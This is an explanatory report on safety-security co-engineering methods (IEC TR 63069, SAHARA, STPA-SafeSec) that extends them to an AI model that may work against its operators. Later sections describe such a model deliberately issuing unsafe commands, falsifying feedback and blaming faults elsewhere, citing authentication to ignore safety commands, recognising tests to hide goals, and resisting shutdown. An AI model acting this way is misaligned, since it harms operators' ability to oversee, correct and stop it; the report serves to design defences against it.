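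Restarting the plant is the dangerous moment because everyone then depends on its safety controllers again. While the plant is stopped, the controllers have much less to do, so a compromised one matters less. After a hardware fault, engineers can replace the part, test it and restart, but after an attack the replacement may pass every test while the intruder still has access to another computer. Before restarting after an attack, engineers therefore have to compare each controller's program with a trusted copy kept offline, check the workstation used to program the controllers, and close the intruder's way in.

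These checks reduce production. Suppose they cost 2 million euros, and an intruder they would catch would otherwise cause an average loss of 100 million euros. The checks are then worthwhile if more than 1 in 50 unexplained shutdowns are attacks. Comparing the programs is quicker and cheaper than the full investigation, so it is worthwhile even when an attack seems much less likely.

TR 63069 has a chapter on incident handling, which IEC defines as detecting, reporting, assessing, responding to and learning from security incidents. The weak point of any such process, as the plant's June shutdown shows, is that it begins only when somebody suspects an attack. IEC's definition of a security incident covers any "adverse event in a system or network", which is wide enough to include an unexplained shutdown. A plant that applied this definition literally would call in its security team before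 restarting.

### An adversarial model inside the perimeter

Unlike the Triton intruders, who had to find a way into the plant's network, an AI model that controls a process is there from the start, with passwords and connections that the owner gave it. If the model may work against its operators, the security environment contains a threat as soon as the model is switched on. Engineers can at least include this threat in the threat assessment under IEC's category of inside attack. BSI's list of mistakes includes assuming that all adversaries are outside the boundary and assuming that everyone with authorised access is trustworthy. Its remedies, minimal privileges and monitoring, apply to software as well as to people.

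The important boundary therefore runs between the model and the safety function. Consider a chemical plant where a model sets the heating and the coolant pumps, while a separate controller cuts the heating if the temperature reaches 90°C. The separation has several parts:

- Like the blade machine's interlock, the safety controller has its own processor, memory and power supply. It also has its own cabling, temperature sensor and switch for the heating.
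- Data can flow from the safety controller to the model, but not back.
- Only a person with a physical key can change the safety program, and the model has no access to the workstation that holds it.
- People who do not rely on the model write and test the safety program.

Two physically separate controllers can still share a weakness if the same AI model wrote the code for both. A plant that uses AI to write safety code therefore needs independent checks, such as tests that people design from the hazard analysis or a computer-checked proof that the heating always stops at the limit.

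This boundary is narrower than IEC's security environment and easier to verify. An inspector can trace the cables, try to send a command from the model's computer, and heat the sensor to see whether the limit shuts off the heating. The safety engineer can then assume that the model cannot disable the limit. The wider threat assessment still has to cover other intruders.

#### How often the limit has to act

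Separation does not stop the model from pushing the process towards the limit. Suppose the safety controller fails on 1 in 500 demands, and past faults have created one demand in ten years. The plant should then overheat about once in 5,000 years. If the model forces a demand every week, the expected interval falls to about ten years, even though the safety controller is as reliable as before.

The hazard analysis should therefore assume that the model can issue any command it has access to at the worst moment. The plant can also limit how many attempts the model gets. If staff disconnect it after the third unexplained shutdown, the chance that the safety controller fails on one of those three demands is about 0.6%. Disconnecting the model requires a fallback for its work, and staff must not raise the limit that triggers the shutdowns to get rid of them. BSI notes that excessive tripping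 can lead people to make improvised changes to a system.

#### What survives of TR 63069

Most of IEC's recommendations still apply, but the assumption behind the safety evaluation needs a different basis.

| Recommendation | With an adversarial model inside |
|---|---|
| Protect safety functions against threats | Survives, with the model on the list of threats |
| Assume effective countermeasures when evaluating safety functions | Fails as a general assumption, but can hold for a tested separation from the model |
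| Keep safety and security measures compatible | Survives, and includes checking that monitoring of the model cannot delay the safety function |
| Join separate risk assessments at a higher level | Survives if neither team treats the model's good record as a fixed failure rate |
| Treat foreseeable misuse and malevolent action separately | Works poorly, because a harmful command may be an error or an attempt to evade control |
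| Prepare for and handle incidents | Survives if people can investigate without relying on the model's own account |

The separation works best where a simple instrument can detect the danger. A temperature limit is easy to build because heat is measurable and the controller can enforce the limit regardless of why the model sent a command for more heat. For a model that writes software or manages accounts, whether an action is harmful may depend on its meaning, which no simple sensor can detect. Engineers can still put fixed limits on what such a model may access, spend or change, but these limits will block some useful work and allow some harmful actions.

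## How does SAHARA rank attacks that could cause accidents?

*SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) presents Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment as an extension of the hazard analysis that carmakers already use. The method passes the most serious attacks on to the safety engineers, whereas IEC TR 63069 lets them assume that the security measures work.

### The hazard rating in ISO 26262

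ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that are likely to kill).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that most drivers could hardly prevent the harm.

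The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but if none of the ratings is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

Steering that suddenly pulls sideways at motorway speed would rate S3, E4 and C3, which makes ASIL D. If the fault were dangerous only on mountain roads the car seldom uses, exposure might fall to E2 and the rating to ASIL B. The lower rating makes sense for a random fault, which will probably occur somewhere else. But an attacker can wait until the car is on a mountain road, so engineers who include an attack in this analysis should rate exposure as if the car were already there.

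### Finding attacks with STRIDE

SAHARA uses STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat types, to find the attacks. Most of the examples below come from *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns* (Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues, 2021), a case study of a steering system.

| Threat type | What it undermines | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A control unit sends messages under another unit's identity |
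| Tampering | Integrity | Someone intercepts a message, changes it and sends it on |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A unit changes log files to claim it sent a message |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A communication protocol leaks a secret key |
| Denial of service | Availability | A unit keeps the shared data line busy, so no other unit can send |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An intruder uses a firewall flaw to take over the car's internet gateway |

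Engineers ask which threat types apply to each part of the system. For a steering request travelling between two control units, Dobaj and colleagues consider tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, then describe a plausible scenario for each.

### From threat to security level

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, break SAHARA down into five steps:

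1. Engineers carry out the ordinary hazard analysis and define a safety goal and a safe state for each hazard.
2. They use STRIDE to model the attacks.
3. They score each threat for the resources it requires (R), the know-how it requires (K) and its criticality (T).
4. They combine the three scores into a security level (SecL).
5. Threats that may violate a safety goal, those with T above 2, go into the further safety analysis.

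Macher and colleagues meant the classification to help engineers decide how many countermeasures a threat needs. The illustrative scales below show how the scoring works.

| Score | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) | Criticality (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing special | None | No effect |
| 1 | A laptop or ordinary tools | General technical training | Annoyance |
| 2 | Specialist equipment | Inside knowledge of the system | Damage to property or loss of privacy |
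| 3 | A costly laboratory | (not used) | Threat to life |

A second illustrative table converts the scores into a security level from 0 to 4. The level is higher when an attack would do more harm or is easier to carry out.

| R + K | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

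### A hijacked steering system

Dobaj and colleagues describe a remote attack that succeeded on a car already on the market. The attackers studied the same model to learn the format of its internal messages, and found the internet address of the target car. They then used known flaws in the gateway's firewall to gain full control of the gateway. From there, a script sent two kinds of false message, one reporting a speed below 5 km/h and one giving steering commands that appeared to come from the parking assistant. The steering unit carried out these commands even at high speed.

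On the illustrative scales, the steering attack needs specialist equipment (R = 2) and inside knowledge (K = 2) and threatens life (T = 3), so its security level is only 1. An attack that anyone with a laptop could use to block the owner's phone app (R = 1, K = 0, T = 1) gets level 2. The steering attack still goes into the safety analysis, because that step depends only on criticality (T). This rule is sensible because an attack can quickly become easier once somebody publishes it or turns it into a ready-made tool.

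In the safety analysis, unwanted steering at motorway speed is an ASIL D hazard, and the safety goal is that it must never happen. The designers had already limited parking commands to low speeds, which protects against a faulty parking assistant as long as the speed reading is correct. However, the attackers falsified both the parking commands and the speed reading. The goal therefore needs a further requirement, such as a speed sensor wired directly to the steering unit, so that an intruder on the shared data line cannot forge its readings.

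### A ranking without a rule for conflicts

Suppose the safety team for a driverless car requires that steering commands always get through, and the security team requires the steering unit to reject any command it cannot authenticate. If a cryptographic key expires while the car is travelling at 120 km/h, the car cannot meet both requirements.

SAHARA gives the hazard an ASIL of D and the attack a security level of 1, but it has no way to convert between the two ratings. Engineers might let the car follow its last authenticated path to a stop, but they would not get that solution from the ranking. Chockalingam and colleagues found that SAHARA does not cover risk evaluation, the stage at which engineers compare risks with agreed criteria and decide how to treat them. Other methods have similar gaps. The SESAME Project's *D4.3 Safety-Security Co-Engineering Framework* (2022) summarises a review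 in which Lyu and colleagues noted a lack of algorithms for resolving safety-security conflicts.

*strideSEA* (2025), which proposes a rival method, adds that SAHARA applies only to cars, analyses impact only qualitatively and does not recommend security controls. A team may therefore learn that a threat needs strong protection but not what kind. Macher and colleagues later added DREAD, which scores damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *TARA+AD* (Loskin, 2023), a master's thesis on security analysis for automated driving, judged the results poor.

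### What ISO/SAE 21434 made standard practice

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard since 2021, makes threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) a regular part of vehicle development. Engineers identify assets and the threats to them, rate the impact, work out how an attack could proceed, rate its feasibility and determine the risk.

Impact covers safety, money, the car's operation and privacy. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives an example of how impact and feasibility ratings combine into a risk level from 1 to 5. A threat with the most severe impact gets a 5 if its feasibility is high and a 3 if low.

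The standard prescribes what to analyse but not how. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) points out that the standard does not define exactly what the rating values mean. Companies can therefore choose their own method, and Dobaj and colleagues name SAHARA as one option.

Loskin compared seven methods, including SAHARA, against 20 criteria from a 2020 draft of the standard. SAHARA fully met two and partly met 11, mainly because it rates only safety impact. The two best methods fully met 18. A carmaker can still use SAHARA to link attacks to hazards, but needs another method to assess data theft and financial loss.

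Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) report in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that security analysis is also becoming common among suppliers, even for chips and software that go into larger components. They work for exida, a consultancy that assesses such products.

### Scoring an adversarial model

Now suppose that an AI model plans the car's path and runs on the computer that sends steering requests. It has a working connection to the steering unit and knows the message format, because it needs both for its job. An outsider would need specialist equipment and inside knowledge to send a dangerous command, whereas the model needs nothing extra. The illustrative tables give these levels:

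| Threat | T | R + K for an outsider | Outsider's level | R + K for the model | Model's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the owner's phone app | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sending a dangerous steering command at speed | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The nuisance ranks above the threat to life when the attacker is an outsider, but below it when the attacker is the model. Every harmful act within the model's permissions has an R + K of zero, so these acts differ only in criticality. The security level is less useful here because the illustrative table assigns level 4 to both property damage and a threat to life, so the team would do better to sort these threats by criticality directly.

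Risk levels under ISO/SAE 21434 have the same problem. One common method rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. Feasibility is always high for an act within the model's permissions, so the steering threat's risk level rises from perhaps 3 to 5 even though the car hasn't changed.

Human insiders also have access, but usually to only part of a system. *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, by Martin, Bramberger and colleagues, includes a battery study in which one possible attacker is a car owner who leases the battery. He tampers with its software to charge faster, because under the lease he does not care how long the battery lasts. He can reach the battery but probably couldn't forge a steering command, so R and K still distinguish between the threats he poses. A model on a central computer may have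 access to both the battery and the steering. The scores remain useful for acts beyond the model's permissions, such as replacing the steering unit's software without the signing key, but the know-how score for such acts is a guess about the model's abilities, and an update to the model may make it wrong.

STRIDE has no obvious category for a model that misuses its own permissions. A model that sends a genuine steering request under its own name has not spoofed an identity, tampered with a message or gained a new privilege. Engineers should therefore add a seventh question, asking what harm each component could do with the permissions it already has.

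Controllability in ISO 26262 refers to the driver, not the system, as Loskin notes. If the model is driving and no person can take over to prevent an accident, the engineer should assume C3 unless an independent device can stop the car.

### Would a scale for privileges repair the method?

A defender of SAHARA could reply that it needs only one more scale. R and K measure what an attacker has to obtain, so another scale could record what the model already has. The simplest version would count the permissions the model still lacks for a harmful act. The count is zero for a dangerous steering command, but it might be one for raising the steering motor's torque limit, which is stored in the steering unit's settings. The first threat would therefore be more urgent, although both have a criticality of 3.

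This would restore some of the lost distinctions and give designers something they can change. They can withdraw a capable model's permission to change settings, which immediately improves the score, even though they cannot remove its knowledge of how steering works. Another joint method, FMVEA, already includes something similar. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, its attack probability includes a rating of how reachable the system is, along with the attacker's motivation and capabilities.

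But permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. A model that may report the car's speed and also send parking commands could repeat the steering attack without breaking into anything. Engineers therefore have to score combinations, and 20 permissions already make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A missing permission may also be easy to get if a password for it is in a file the model can read. The count should cover every permission the model can obtain, including those nobody meant to grant, and finding these takes the same kind of search as finding an intruder's route.

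The scale is worth adding as a guide to which permissions to remove first. It should not be used to decide which threats the safety engineers see, because a wrong count could then hide a threat to life. SAHARA's existing rule, which uses only criticality, is safer for that.

A model that steers the car needs permission to send steering commands, so the threat from those commands will keep a count of zero however carefully the designers set permissions. The designers can only limit the harm, for example with a separate device that caps the steering angle at high speed. The cap must still let the car swerve around an obstacle, so choosing it means weighing a safety requirement against a security requirement. SAHARA has no rule for doing this.

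## Can STPA-SafeSec find and settle conflicts in a control loop?

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers first list the commands that could do harm, then ask what could cause them. The method builds on the idea that a safeguard can limit a dangerous command whatever caused it, as a cap on the steering angle does. STPA-SafeSec extends STPA to attacks. It shows more clearly than SAHARA's ranking where safety and security requirements interact, but engineers still have to choose between them.

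### Accidents as failures of control

An accident can happen even when every part works as intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switches off a thruster in mid-air because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed. A fault tree handles this case badly because no part has failed.

In STPA, such an accident is a failure of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a basic control loop, and the brakes of an airliner have all its parts:

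- The controller decides which commands to give. Here it is a computer that receives braking requests from the pilots.
- The actuator carries out the commands, in this case with hydraulic valves.
- The controlled process is the turning of the wheels.
- The sensor reports back, for example by measuring wheel speed.

The controller chooses commands by applying its control algorithm (a set of rules) to its process model (its beliefs about the process). One loop can also control another's controller, as when air traffic controllers instruct the pilots who command the brake computer. A diagram of all the loops, called a control structure, shows which commands and reports the designers have provided for, but according to the handbook it "does not assume obedience".

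The analysis has four steps. Engineers define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. In the third step they check every command for four ways of being unsafe:

| A command can be unsafe if it is | Example with aircraft brakes |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The brakes do not act after landing |
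| Given when harmful | The brakes act during take-off, when the aircraft is already too fast to stop on the runway |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brakes act several seconds after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The brakes release while the aircraft is still moving fast |

The first two rows show how STPA can expose a conflict. One requirement calls for braking and the other forbids it, so they contradict each other until engineers specify when each applies. The brake computer then needs feedback that distinguishes a landing from a take-off, such as weight on the wheels and throttle position.

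This settles a conflict only if the controller can detect which situation it is in. The Germanwings cockpit door had no way to detect whether the pilot locking it was keeping out a hijacker or planning a crash.

### What STPA-Sec added and what it left out

William Young and Nancy Leveson extended the method to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec. It changes only the last step, where engineers also look for deliberate causes. Later researchers added prompts such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and intentional congestion of the feedback path. A team analysing the brakes would consider a forged wheel-speed reading as well as a broken sensor. The team starts from the losses, so it can begin without a list of possible attackers.

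Ivo Friedberg and colleagues proposed STPA-SafeSec in 2017 because they found STPA-Sec too abstract and its view of security too narrow. STPA-Sec covers a security flaw only if it could lead to an unsafe command, so the analysis might leave out a leak of customer data.

An STPA diagram shows functions rather than the equipment that attackers break into. The *STPA Handbook* describes a command to a remotely piloted aircraft that passes through a button, an encoder, a network switch, a radio transmitter, a satellite and a receiver. It advises engineers to leave these out of the first diagram and draw a single arrow instead. The arrow keeps the diagram readable for a safety engineer but hides six places where an attacker could interfere.

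### The method applied to a generator

Friedberg and colleagues tried out STPA-SafeSec on a power-grid problem called synchronous islanding, in which a local generator keeps supplying a small area (the island) after a circuit breaker has cut it off from the main grid. The generator has to stay in step with the grid so that operators can reconnect the island without a jolt.

Both voltages rise and fall 50 times a second, and engineers express the timing gap between them as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. If both have the same strength V, the voltage across the open breaker is 2V × sin(angle/2). That is 17% of V at 10° and 141% at 90°. Closing the breaker at 90° would send a surge through the generator that could wreck it.

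The following walk-through applies the method to such a generator, with a simplified layout and invented figures.

1. Losses and hazards: the losses are injury, a wrecked generator and a blackout on the island. One hazard is that the breaker closes while the voltages are out of step. Another is that the island cannot reconnect before its fuel runs out.
2. Constraints: the safety constraint is that the breaker must not close at a gap above 10°. The security constraint is that no outsider may forge, alter, delay or block the measurements and commands.
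3. Control layer: a controller compares the two voltages, adjusts the generator's speed and closes the breaker when the gap is small. "Close" is unsafe when the gap is large.
4. Component layer: the engineers replace each arrow with real equipment. The arrow for the grid's voltage becomes a measuring device at a distant substation, a satellite clock that time-stamps its readings, a router and a communications link.
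5. Security causes: for each component, the engineers ask how an attacker could use it to bring about the unsafe command.
6. Hazard scenarios: they connect each cause to a loss.
7. Mitigation: they look for the measure that blocks the most serious scenarios.

#### From a false clock to a wrecked generator

Suppose an attacker sends the substation's clock a false satellite signal that shifts its time by 5 milliseconds. A full cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so the grid's phase reading is now wrong by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The controller adjusts the generator until the measured phase gap is zero and then closes the breaker, although the real gap is 90°. The surge damages the generator, and the island loses power.

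As on the spacecraft, the controller followed its rules correctly but acted on false information. The component layer also helps the engineers see that digitally signing the measurements would not have solved the problem, because the genuine device would have signed the wrong time.

A second clock at the substation would expose the shift, but a better remedy is a relay beside the breaker. The relay measures the voltage on both sides through short wires, without a satellite clock or network, and blocks closing while the phase difference is above 10°. It also protects the generator against forged messages and a bug in the controller, because it blocks the last step in each of these scenarios.

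#### The conflict that remains

With the relay in place, an attacker who keeps the clock wrong can no longer wreck the generator, but can keep the island from reconnecting because the relay blocks every attempt. If the generator has six hours of fuel, the island blacks out after that. The engineers can foresee this if they repeat the third step with the relay included, because the "close" command may then be missing when it is needed.

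They could plan for it by stopping the generator, letting the island go dark for a few minutes and then reconnecting the dead lines, which have no voltage to be out of step. For most customers this is much better than a wrecked generator, though it may not be for a hospital without batteries.

STPA-SafeSec leads engineers to the choice between a short blackout and a damaged machine, and requires them to state it precisely. It doesn't provide a way to compare the two losses, so engineers must get costs, or a rule for which loss takes priority, from another source.

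### The evidence on such methods

Most of the fourteen methods that Kolb and colleagues compared share this weakness, as they extend or merge fault trees and attack trees without adding anything specific to safety-security interactions. The STPA family is one of the few that start from the system's structure, and their survey lists the islanded generator as its application. According to the survey, the STPA family gives engineers a set of potential hazards and undesired behaviours.

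A larger review by Kavallieratos and colleagues in 2020 covered 68 co-engineering methods. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, summarise its counts:

| Feature | Methods out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Do not address conflict resolution | 49 |
| Designed for a single field of application | 45 |
| Have no software tool | 41 |
| Include ways to communicate results to stakeholders | 28 |
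| Draw on relevant standards | 20 |

These counts cover the methods' features, not their performance. A method that addresses conflict resolution may still do it badly, and a team using one of the other 49 may settle its conflicts well by discussing them.

Researchers also disagree about whether to merge safety and security analyses. Of the 68 methods, 31 combine them into one process, as STPA-SafeSec does, and 37 link two separate processes. Eames and Moffett argued in 1999 that merging is inappropriate in most situations. Linked processes let each profession keep its own techniques without retraining. The argument for merging is that both professions work from one diagram, so neither can overlook a component that the other has drawn.

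Sabaliauskaite and colleagues link the processes in their method for carmakers. The safety, security and development teams meet at set points in the project, fill in tables of safety goals against security goals, and mark the pairs that support each other or conflict. They then look for alternatives to the conflicting measures. This would be progress for many companies, since an earlier survey of European carmakers and suppliers found that most did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other.

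Such a table can miss a conflict that involves three requirements. Suppose a controller has to encrypt every message, respond within 20 milliseconds and keep its old, certified processor. The old processor may be fast enough only without encryption, while a new one may be able to encrypt messages and still respond in time. Any two of the requirements are then compatible, so the table shows no conflict, but no design can meet all three.

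#### Does it matter which analysis comes first?

STPA-Sec puts the security analysis last. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen tested the reverse order in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (2019), using ReVolt, a three-metre model of a concept for an autonomous cargo ship. They had already analysed it in the usual order for an earlier study.

They first looked for a technique to supplement STPA-Sec. A data flow diagram, which traces where information enters a system, moves through it and is stored, revealed five further threats, most of them unencrypted links. Descriptions of how people might misuse the system revealed two, attack trees and a business-process diagram revealed one each, and a model of social interactions revealed none.

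The team then drew a data flow diagram before looking for unsafe commands. This time the diagram included links that had seemed irrelevant to control, such as a 4G connection, and they found four more communication paths that needed encryption. Interference with any of them could lead to an unsafe command. Torkildson and colleagues concluded that starting with security reveals more safety risks, and recommended a further security analysis at the end.

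The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The team knew the boat better the second time, and it changed both the order of the analyses and the diagram, so the extra findings may have nothing to do with the order. A fairer test would give two new teams the same boat and diagrams and vary only which analysis came first. The result does support the more modest claim that a diagram of control loops leaves out links an attacker can use.

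### A controller with goals of its own

Suppose the operators replace the generator's controller with an AI model, and the model has goals that its developers did not intend. It knows that the gap is 90° and closes the breaker anyway. Most of the usual remedies for an unsafe command no longer help:

| Cause of the unsafe command | Usual remedy | Does it help if the command is deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
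| False belief about the gap | Second clock or better sensor | No, the model's belief is already correct |
| Late or missing feedback | Faster or duplicate link | No, the model has the feedback it needs |
| Flawed control algorithm | Correct the program and test it again | Only if developers can find and change what drives the command |
| Any of these | Relay beside the breaker | Yes, if the model cannot alter or get round the relay |

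The third row could be used to defend STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI systems, lists improper control algorithms among the causes that analysts should consider, along with missing feedback loops and incorrect process models. A model with unintended goals arguably has an improper control algorithm. But the model may hide those goals if it recognises a test, so a test good enough to find an ordinary flaw could miss them.

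The possibility of an adversarial model weakens the first three steps of STPA much less. The command "close" is unsafe at 90° regardless of who sends it or why, so the engineers can list unsafe commands without a theory of the model's motives. They can prioritize measures that limit the command itself, as the relay does.

#### False beliefs one level up

STPA's usual explanation works again if the analysis moves up to the people who supervise the model. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat the AI as part of the controlled process and put a human controller above it. In one of their scenarios, the AI obeys a kill switch only when this supports or does not interfere with its own goals. They trace the failure to a flaw in the human controller's process model, the mistaken belief that the AI had the goals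 its designers intended.

Feedback would normally correct such a belief, but an adversarial AI might manipulate the feedback to avoid oversight. If the model that runs the generator also writes the reports operators read, it can close the breaker at the wrong moment and blame the grid, and the operators would then look for a fault there.

Engineers can check for this by marking every feedback arrow in the control structure that the model can write, alter or delay, and then seeing which arrows remain for each hazard. If none remain, everything the operators know about that hazard depends on the model. A display wired directly to the relay would give them an independent reading of the gap. The check is useful even if nobody suspects the model, because it also shows where a single software fault could mislead everyone.

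Barrett and colleagues also describe an AI that exploits authentication. A model should check that a command comes from its real supervisor, but a model with other goals might use this security measure as a pretext for ignoring a safety command, by claiming that the supervisor is an imposter. The conflict disappears if a separate device checks the command and carries it out.

Refusal can also be safe, as in another of their scenarios, where an AI disobeys because the command itself would put the system in a hazardous state. An operator who misreads a display might order the breaker closed at 40°, and a well-behaved model would be right to refuse. From the control room, this may look just like a refusal by a model with its own goals. The relay again helps because it blocks the breaker in both cases, so the operators don't have to judge the model's motives first.

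The framework leaves out AI systems that act as controllers, groups of AI agents, and the problem of giving a model the right goals. Its only demonstration is a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to spot bomb threats in chat messages. Many of the causes it lists fitted the case, but the team that compiled the list also applied it.

It is still unclear whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than people, and such systems may be uncontrollable. Barrett and colleagues reply that modelling could still be useful if it showed designers that they should not build the system. But the analysis would have to reveal the problem, and a diagram with every command and feedback arrow in place can look reassuring even if the AI can ignore them all.

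### STPA inside AI companies

Researchers have also applied STPA to AI agents that work inside the companies that develop them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) considers an agent of unknown trustworthiness that has access to valuable research code. It lists 18 hazards and examines the theft of intellectual property in more detail.

One unsafe action is that staff detect an attempted theft but are slow to shut the agent down. Mylius traces the delay to competitive pressure to finish the research, security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, and a belief that closer monitoring will be enough. Testing the model would not reveal any of these causes. They could all arise without an adversarial model, although such a model would benefit from the delay.

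The same table of unsafe actions shows a conflict, because it lists both shutdowns that come too late or never and shutdowns that happen without any theft or last too long. Mylius's list of losses includes lost research productivity, so a fuller analysis could examine both problems. The demonstration follows up only the late shutdown. A company that stopped there would have a list of reasons to shut down faster but no information about the losses false alarms cause.

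Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach a similar finding for a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, which they reconstruct from public documents. Their control structure has an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, all acting on the company's code. The oversight team may stop the agent too late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning arrives late.

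They also question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough given how fast an agent acts. An agent that makes one change every 20 seconds makes 90 changes in that time. Later changes may depend on earlier ones, so late detection also makes them harder to undo.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method, which checks early descriptions of a system for missing controls. They found that the public safety frameworks of AI companies name someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. The companies may have assigned that task internally without publishing it. If they haven't, the command to restrict deployment will tend to be missing when it is needed.

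Carlucci and colleagues found a subtler problem with feedback by using a third method, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work combine. A reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and the explanation shapes what even a careful reviewer expects to find. This happens even if the agent has no hidden aim, but an agent with one could use the effect. They caution that the method assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring.

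Neither study confirms that these problems occur in a real company. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings because judging severity and likelihood requires records that only the developers have. A company could find out with modest effort. Mylius reports that two Google engineers used STPA part-time for five months to study the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

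#### Who should do the analysis?

STPA divides the work into many small questions, which Mylius sees as an opportunity to give part of it to language models. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose ways each unsafe command could arise and a separate instance group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

The risk is greater if the company suspects the model it is analysing. A model that helps to list the ways it could evade control might leave out the one it would use, and nobody would notice. The company can still use AI to produce more scenarios, provided that people or an unrelated model have first made their own list. An extra scenario does little harm beyond the time needed to check it, so people only need to keep control over removing scenarios.

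#### Missing links and combinations

The boat's 4G connection shows what STPA can miss when the model is adversarial. A control structure contains the links that designers think of as control, but a model trying to get round its limits can use any link it has, such as a maintenance log that another program reads and acts on. Engineers should therefore add a data flow diagram that covers everything the model can read or write, including files and accounts unrelated to its task.

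Combinations of commands are harder to find. The generator's relay allows the breaker to close at a gap of 9°. Suppose the model first sets the generator to 51 cycles a second, which customers would hardly notice, and the breaker takes a tenth of a second to close. The generator gains 360° a second on the grid, or 36° while the breaker is closing. The contacts meet at 45°, with 77% of normal voltage across them.

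An engineer who checks "speed up" and "close" separately could approve both, even though together they can damage the generator. A model trying to cause that damage would have reason to search for the pair. The relay can prevent this by also checking the difference in speed. If that difference is a tenth of a cycle per second, the phase gap grows by less than 4° while the breaker closes. To find other harmful combinations, the engineers can give a search program all the model's permissions on a simulated generator and have it look for command sequences that cause damage.

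## What changes when the component may resist being shut down?

Engineers can rely on the relay beside a generator's breaker because it behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. It may stick or burn out, but it cannot detect a test. Designers of ordinary shutdown systems assume that every part involved in a stop does nothing to keep the machine running, fails at random rather than when failure would do the most harm, and behaves in tests as it would in real danger.

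An AI model that controls a process may break all of these assumptions. In a contested shutdown, the component may try to prevent or delay the stop, or make it harmful to the people who order it.

### What a test shows about a relay and about a model

A failure on demand occurs when a safety function does not act although a real danger requires it. Such failures often stay hidden, because a relay that has stuck closed looks normal until somebody needs it to open. Engineers therefore test the relay at fixed intervals and calculate its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) with a standard formula:

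PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests, and T is the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the relay almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed since then grows steadily to about λ × T just before the next test, so the average over the interval is half that. With a rate of 0.000001 an hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average is about 0.0044, or one failure in 230 demands. That meets safety integrity level 2. Monthly tests would lower the average to about 0.0004.

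Suppose a plant relies on an AI model to stop working when an operator sends a stop command. Operators test the command every month, and the model stops every time. An engineer who put this record into the formula would estimate a failure rate close to zero. But the formula assumes that a component that works in a test would also work on a real demand a moment later. A model that can distinguish tests from real commands may pass every test and ignore the first real command. Its true probability of failure on a real command could be anything from 0 to 1, and more frequent tests would not narrow that range.

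Tests still provide evidence if the model sometimes mistakes a test for a real stop command. Suppose the engineers estimate a 10% chance that the model would refuse a real stop command, and suppose such a model complies only when it recognises a test. The table shows how much of that 10% chance remains after 20 passed tests.

| Share of tests that the model recognises | Remaining chance that it would refuse a real stop |
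|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if each test were an independent chance to catch the model resisting. If the operators always test on the first Monday of the month, while the process is running smoothly, a clue that lets the model recognise one test will let it recognise all of them. How closely the tests resemble a real stop therefore matters more than how many the model has passed.

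### Why a goal can give a reason to resist

The theory of contested shutdown does not assume that a machine fears death. In a phrase from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that several papers repeat, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, will usually achieve less of that goal once somebody switches it off. (When these papers write that an agent "prefers" or "wants" something, they mean that it acts as if it did.)

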